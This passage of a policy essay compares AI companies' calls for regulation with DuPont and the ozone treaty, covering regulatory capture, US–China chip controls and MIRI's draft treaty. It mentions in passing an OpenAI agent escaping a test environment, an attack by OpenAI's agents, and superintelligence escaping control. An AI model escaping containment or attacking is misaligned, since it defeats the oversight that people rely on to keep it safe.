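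Companies have divided most openly over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Shortly before the employees' letter, nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Anthropic did not sign. Willison (2026) quotes its reply that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

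Berkowitz found no Chinese developer with second thoughts like those of the American companies in September. Zhipu, one of the larger Chinese developers, signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but none of the main Chinese developers is known to have asked for a binding limit on its own models.

### How strong is the threat at home?

When DuPont changed its position, American regulators were already demanding an 85% cut in CFCs. AI companies face a lot of legal trouble, but none of it is as definite as that demand.

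California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that month that the state alleges the July attack by OpenAI's agents was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could be expensive and might force it to change how it designs its models.

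A court could order better safeguards, and the commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but neither has an obvious way to limit how capable a model may be. California sued two months after Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace, so the suit cannot have prompted their calls. The commission's inquiry began in the summer and might have contributed to them.

State laws are milder than what Amodei is asking for. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Companies that only wanted to escape those laws would have done better to support a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

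Congress could do more. Legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats will control both chambers from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. But President Trump opposes strict rules, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. A severe federal limit therefore looks unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind.

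OpenAI and Anthropic still have reason to worry about how politicians would respond to a worse accident. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others set. In this respect the two companies resemble DuPont, though the threat they face is more distant.

### The next model sells without a ban

DuPont could not sell its substitutes while cheaper CFCs were legal. AI developers do not have this problem, because customers will pay extra for a more capable model, as they did for Fable 5. A ban on superintelligence would leave the companies with only their existing products.

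Existing models will also earn less and less, since the price of a given level of ability is falling quickly. Thin profits gave DuPont a reason to stop making CFCs, but they give AI companies a reason to train the next model as soon as possible. Nvidia, by contrast, already makes large profits on the chips that a limit would affect.

Anthropic could profit in a different way from a milder rule. It already lets in outside evaluators, and in November it promised an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A law requiring these measures would cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. This advantage is much smaller than DuPont's, though, because a rival can bring in evaluators within months.

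Investors did not seem to think the plan would hurt Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published the plan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Investors may also have assumed that Congress would not pass the law.

AI companies may support limits partly to recruit and keep staff, a motive that matters less in the chemical industry. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that rivals took an interest in those practices when candidates turned those companies down. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

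### Do Chinese models play the part of European CFCs?

After the United States acted against CFC sprays without Europe, DuPont wanted any further limits to apply to its European competitors too. Similarly, if the United States limited only its own AI developers, they could lose business to Chinese open-weight models.

Chinese AI companies are already winning American customers. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports two examples from David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. The start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor each trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 further on their own data. They could run the model on their own computers, so they did not have to send data to China.

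European CFCs were as good as American ones, but the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. Amodei wrote in September that democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead. If the lead is six months, then by Gould and Bostock's estimate a 60-day wait would use up about 70% of it, and a one-year pause would last twice as long as the lead. Once the lead was gone, American developers would be charging for models when customers could download equally good ones for free.

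Competition from China gives American companies a reason to want an agreement that binds Chinese developers, and also a reason to keep racing until there is one. DuPont felt much more pressure to seek an agreement than to race, because it had no technical lead in CFCs to protect. Amodei's proposals reflect both pressures. He supports talks with China, but he also backs export controls, which don't need China's consent as a treaty would. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills he supports that are meant to hold China back by restricting its access to advanced chips.

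Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he argues for pausing immediately and then trying to negotiate a slowdown with China.

An open-weight model would also be harder to control than a shipment of CFCs. Governments could stop imports of CFCs from countries outside the Montreal Protocol, and old stocks eventually ran out. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so a limit would have to stop developers from training or releasing it.

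### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself, and Stigler thought this was usual. Sacks calls Amodei's plan an obvious example. His main argument, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, is that testing, audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A large developer can spread them over one family of models, but a small company that adapts many models for different customers cannot.

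To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rules cost every developer $100 million a year. That is 0.25% of sales for a company that sells $40 billion a year, but twice the sales of a start-up that sells $50 million. If the start-ups give up and the large company can then raise its prices by 2%, it gains $800 million a year, eight times what the rules cost it.

The critics also note that the developers could slow down without a law. In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so, writing that a refusal would show they were after regulatory capture. An agreement among companies to slow their output would also look a lot like a cartel. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes that accusation from the right. On the left, Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

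One reply is that Amodei's terms cover frontier models, so they would not apply to a company that adapts small models for businesses. That is true only if the law sets the threshold high enough. Safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, and a law that covered those would impose the costs that Sacks describes.

Amodei's proposals are the best evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants regulation to protect itself. A company with that aim would normally ask for one mild federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei argues that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. He would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs.

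Sacks's dare also has an answer, because a developer can gain from waiting if its rival waits too but lose by waiting alone. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year if both race. If both wait, each earns $9 billion and values the lower risk of disaster at $3 billion. If only one waits, the risk hardly falls and it loses some customers to the other.

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
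| **Company waits** | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| **Company races** | $13 billion | $10 billion |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would do better if both waited. A fine of more than $4 billion for racing would solve the problem. The companies could not easily solve it themselves, because agreeing on a pace might break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

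The dispute is over one number in the table, the profit each company makes if they all wait. If waiting together reduces that profit from $10 billion to $9 billion, only a company that cares about the risk will ask for a law. If waiting together raises profits, because the companies spend less on research and face fewer new rivals, greed is enough to explain the request. The rise in Anthropic's share price fits the second case slightly better, but Amodei's position on state laws and liability fits the first much better.

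The companies have also accepted part of Sacks's dare. Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. But these steps were small. Using his model, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continued, though he thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to impose.

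Philip Morris publicly sympathised with the tobacco treaty while trying to weaken it, so a company's public support for regulation does not prove that it wants regulation. OpenAI's support calls for similar caution because Brockman helped fund a campaign against candidates who want strict AI rules before he co-wrote the company's November proposal. The changes that AI companies' lobbyists ask for once Congress has a detailed bill will be better evidence of the companies' position.

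### When self-interest would spoil the rule

DuPont's motives did little harm to the ozone treaty because the treaty capped the tonnage of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. DuPont could make money from its substitutes only if customers stopped using CFCs, and the ozone layer's recovery depended on the same change. Governments also required deeper cuts than DuPont had asked for, and Congress taxed part of what CFC makers stood to gain from the resulting shortage.

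An AI rule would be worse if companies could profit from it without reducing the danger. Audits are one risk, because a developer could pass them all and still train a model that nobody can control. Another is a poorly chosen measure. OpenAI proposes to track progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text:

*perplexity = 1 ÷ the typical probability the model gave to the word that came next*

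A model that typically gives the right word a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better one that gives it a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate. But developers also train models by trial and error to carry out tasks, which can make a model much more capable as an agent without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous. OpenAI might have chosen the measure in good faith, but governments should have outsiders check it before putting it in a law.

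Companies could also use a weak rule to block a stronger one. A federal law that set modest duties and stopped states from adding to them might leave the public less protected than before. High fixed costs would also do harm if they kept out a newcomer, such as LawZero, with a safer design. The Montreal Protocol was easy to tighten, which limited the damage a company could do by asking for weak rules at the start.

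### Which limits the companies have reason to support

| | A US law on testing and pace | A lasting international ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear of stricter rules at home** | OpenAI and Anthropic pass in part | No company passes, because no likely American law is as strict as the ban |
| **Present product earns little** | Matters less, because sales continue | No company passes, because each needs new models or demand for them |
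| **Advantage in the replacement** | Anthropic passes in part, since it already does some of what the law would require | No company passes, because nobody has the replacement |
| **Binds rivals** | Covers American developers but not Chinese ones | Passes if China joins and complies |

Anthropic has broken ranks over a domestic law by publicly supporting binding limits that much of the industry has not accepted. OpenAI has come close but has not yet said what the limit would be or who would enforce it. Google DeepMind and Musk have endorsed a direction, Microsoft has endorsed regulation in general, and Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese developers have not joined them. No leading developer supports an unconditional ban on superintelligence, and Amodei has argued against even a pause.

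A company that supports a mild limit can come to support a strict one. In 1988 new ozone measurements persuaded DuPont within days to give up CFCs altogether. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But scientists have no agreed way to measure whether that is true, so bad news about AI is less likely to settle the question that quickly.

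## What could make governments join an AI agreement

Only governments can make a treaty, so a binding limit on AI would need their consent even if every company wanted one. In the earlier cases, reluctant governments gave way because countries outside the agreement lost trade, richer countries paid them, other members outvoted them, or the United States threatened another of their industries. Some of these methods could also work for AI, but they would work least well on the United States and China, the countries that matter most to an agreement.

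### Cutting outsiders off from chips

Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol risked losing customers. An AI treaty could instead cut off outsiders' supply of chips, because very few companies can make the best ones. Most of these chips depend on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories in Taiwan and ASML's lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML makes lithography machines precise enough for the most advanced chips. Scher guesses that about three factories produce the main processing part of all these chips. MIRI names high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, as another bottleneck.

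*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of MIRI's proposal on the If Anyone Builds It book website, would use these bottlenecks. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, with inspectors tracking every sale. Selling chips or chip-making machines to non-members would normally be illegal. Members would have to pass a risk assessment before buying the machines, because a country with its own chip factory could leave the treaty more easily.

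To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose imported chips would let a country earn $10 billion a year from permitted AI and another $3 billion from training models that the treaty forbids. Inside the treaty, it earns $10 billion. Outside, it has only the chips it can make or smuggle. If those replace a share *s* of the imports, staying out is worth

*s × $13 billion*,

so the country should join unless it can replace more than 77% of the chips. Most countries could replace almost none.

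China is the main exception, and American export controls are already a test of how far it can manage alone. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best AI chip China can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Bessent gave no figures, and he has an interest in presenting the controls as a success. The low orders could also mean Chinese companies need American chips less than he thinks.

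Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting computing power in other countries. In mid-November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to supply advanced American AI chips to customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). American investigators are also looking into possible chip smuggling. The controls have probably slowed China down, but Chinese developers have still produced models good enough to win American customers.

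US controls on chip exports are also a poor way to persuade China to accept a limit on AI training. A country outside the Montreal Protocol could escape most of the import bans by obeying the treaty's limits, but China cannot end the chip controls by restraining its AI developers. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for a training limit that inspectors could check. But the controls encourage China to improve its own chips, another case of induced innovation, and the offer will lose value as those chips improve.

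### What a fund would have to offer

Most countries do not train frontier models and would lose little at first from a training limit. But they would give up the chance to build such models later, and would probably want secure access to other countries' AI in return. Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging countries to join with "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", but do not say how much access or who would pay. They compare this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons but kept access to nuclear power.

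The draft on the book's website would also have members fund an international agency, on a scale based on United Nations dues. Members could contribute more for safety research and for helping one another use safe AI. The draft has no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund, which paid developing countries to replace CFCs.

A fund for access to computing would be affordable. Giving each of 100 countries $200 million of computing a year would cost $20 billion, or about 5% of Nvidia's data centre sales at their current rate. That is still many times the Multilateral Fund's initial budget.

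Donors would also have to choose between giving a country chips and renting it computing power in a monitored data centre. Renting would be safer, because a country could use donated chips for forbidden training. But a government might not want its hospitals to depend on computers that a foreign power could switch off, so it would probably need a guarantee that donors could not withdraw access over an unrelated dispute.

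Payments for giving up AI development could also encourage governments to announce frontier AI projects mainly so that others would pay them to stop. The Multilateral Fund had less of this problem because it paid to replace equipment and chemicals that factories were already using.

No fund could compensate China for accepting a limit on AI. Its economy produces about $20 trillion a year, so if AI would add one percentage point to annual growth, a limit would cost China about $1 trillion a year by the fifth year. The only realistic compensation is for the United States to accept the same limit.

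### No organisation can outvote the two leaders

The whaling nations already belonged to a commission that could set catch limits by a three-quarters majority, so opponents of whaling could reach that majority by recruiting new members.

No international body has that kind of power over AI. The United Nations created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither can bind a government. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them. Countries without frontier developers could pass a resolution in the General Assembly, much as governments without whalers did at Stockholm in 1972, but like the Stockholm resolution, it would not be binding.

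A new treaty could create such a body, and the two versions of MIRI's proposal do so differently.

| | November 2025 draft | Version on the book's website |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive council** | The United States and China at first | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council |
| **Most decisions** | Both must agree | Majority vote |
| **Changes to the main text** | Both must agree | No member may reject them |

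The second version would make it much easier to tighten the training limit, since eight of the 15 council members could outvote the United States and China together. But it would also make both countries less likely to join. Whaling nations joined their commission decades before anyone used it against them, whereas the American and Chinese governments would know from the start that they could be outvoted. The November draft avoids this problem by giving each of them a veto, so neither could have a stricter limit imposed on it.

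### The positions of Washington and Beijing

American fishing sanctions worked on whaling nations because the United States had no whaling companies left and controlled fishing grounds that Japan valued more than whaling. The United States has the companies with the most to lose from an AI agreement, and no other country controls anything that Washington clearly values more than AI. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips or lithography machines, but both depend on American military protection.

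President Trump gave two different reasons in late 2026 for opposing strict rules. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he said in September that "whoever wins AI wins". In November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", but said he did not want regulation to leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He also said that China had no such restrictions, according to the Reuters report *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

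A treaty that bound China equally would address the American fear of coming second, but it would not satisfy a president who thinks the United States can win and that winning is worth the risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead.

Trump was firmer at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, where he opposed "any form of robust regulation" and said "we won't allow that to happen". Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, reported that he opposed "globalist regulation" instead (*Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*). If that version is right, he was objecting to international rules in particular and may be more open to American ones. Either position rules out the kind of treaty MIRI wants for as long as he holds it.

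China sounds more willing to cooperate. At the same summit, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control and for countries to work together on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Xi also called AI an engine of growth and urged its wider use. A government can support human control and still build much more capable AI, and Xi is not known to have proposed a limit on training.

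The two governments have agreed on smaller steps, none of which limits how capable AI can become. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work.

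### Why military value makes AI different

The earlier agreements also affected armed forces, but only slightly. Engineers replaced sperm whale oil with other lubricants. Armed forces used halons to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, and after production ended they could rely on existing stocks and essential-use exemptions.

An army that changed its lubricant or saved its halon for emergencies was no weaker against its enemies. A fire extinguisher works equally well whether or not the other side has a better one. But much of AI's military value lies in having better systems than a rival. A government could stockpile halon for decades, but old AI models would lose much of their value if a rival kept training new ones. Bessent made this argument when he said that the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American developers to keep their lead.

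The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals and both valued their nuclear weapons, but they agreed to cut their arsenals because each could check that the other was doing the same. These treaties are therefore a closer precedent for AI than the agreements on whaling or CFCs. However, governments owned the missiles, while private companies develop most frontier AI.

### When restraint would serve a government's own interests

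Scher argues that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons in a way that makes an agreement easier. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over its enemies, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its owner too. On this view, winning the race to build one would be worthless, so each government would have its own reason to stop.

How well this works depends on how likely a government thinks control would be to fail. Suppose a government scores controlling the first superintelligence at 100, a world where nobody builds one at 60, a rival controlling it at 20 and nobody controlling it at 0. Suppose also that if both countries race, each is equally likely to finish first.

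| | If the chance of losing control is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Both stop** | 60 | 60 |
| **Both race** | 54 | 30 |
| **This country races alone** | 90 | 50 |
| **This country stops alone** | 18 | 10 |

At 10%, the government prefers a treaty to a race, but it would do better still by cheating. It would keep to the treaty only if it expected cheating to cost it more than 30 points. At 50%, it has no reason to cheat as long as its rival has stopped. The change comes where

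*100 × (1 − chance of losing control) = 60*,

which is at 40%. But even at 50% the government would race if it thought its rival was racing, because stopping alone would not remove the danger. It therefore has to believe that the danger is high and also that the other side has really stopped.

The level of risk that would stop a government from cheating depends heavily on the scores. A score of zero for extinction makes it only 20 points worse than a rival's victory. If extinction scored −400 instead, any risk above 8% would be enough. A government that scored extinction that low and accepted many experts' estimate of about 10% would therefore want to stop if its rival did.

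A government might also reject the argument because it believes its own engineers could keep a superintelligence under control, even if a rival's could not. Or it might want AI well short of superintelligence, which could give it a large military advantage with little risk of escaping control. Each improvement to that AI could look worthwhile on its own, but nobody knows which one would make it too capable to control. Scher and colleagues wrote in their 2025 draft that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

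### How MIRI's draft would be enforced

Enforcement has to cover members that would gain from cheating as well as governments that never join. If one member suspected another of cheating, the accused country would have five days to explain. In the version on the book's website, a majority of the executive council could also order an inspection, and the suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. A country found breaking the rules might have to accept closer monitoring, give up chips or face sanctions.

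If a member had credible evidence that a country or group was trying to build superintelligence, it could also take what the draft calls "protective actions" against them. The member should normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, it could hack the project to sabotage it, or attack the facilities with military force. It would have to limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the project ended. The council would review the action afterwards.

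These powers would apply to countries that had never joined or had left. Japan could leave the whaling commission and go back to commercial whaling the next month. A country leaving this treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and let inspectors remove or disable its large groups of AI chips. It could still face an attack later if it tried to build superintelligence.

### Objections to the enforcement terms

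The legal basis for military action is weak. The UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and training a model is not obviously an armed attack. Under the draft, members would not treat a justified strike as aggression, but a country that never signed would not have agreed to this.

Military threats are also much less believable against nuclear powers. The United States and China are unlikely to bomb each other's data centres. Either could punish cheating more safely by resuming its own AI development, just as either side in a Cold War arms treaty could resume building weapons. But this would deter cheating only if neither side could get too far ahead before the other noticed.

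Large projects are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Scher notes that one H100 chip uses about as much as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town. Smaller projects are much harder to find. Under the same assumptions as before, 1,000 hidden chips could reach the draft's training limit in just over three weeks while using as much power as 1,000 homes. Someone who kept to the 16 chips the draft allows outside monitored facilities would need about four years.

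Open cheating could be fast too, because countries would keep their existing chips. If a current frontier training run costs $500 million and each chip-hour costs $2.50, the run takes about 200 million chip-hours. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips could complete that run in about 12 weeks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but people would then lose much of the AI they already use.

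Critics also fear that the monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Inspectors could interview former AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave one to 10 people in control of superintelligence. They may be right about that danger, but a government could misuse the monitoring powers immediately. Scher and colleagues also accept that inspections might reveal commercial or military secrets, and Scher calls checking compliance with the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

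MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. It suggests that the United States and China first track the chips within their borders, set up secure communications and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Later they would warn each other before major training runs, and only after that negotiate limits. The channel the two countries agreed on in September resembles one of these early steps. The Vienna Convention on ozone was just as modest in 1985, and governments agreed to cut CFCs two and a half years later, though by then the American government was pressing for the cuts.
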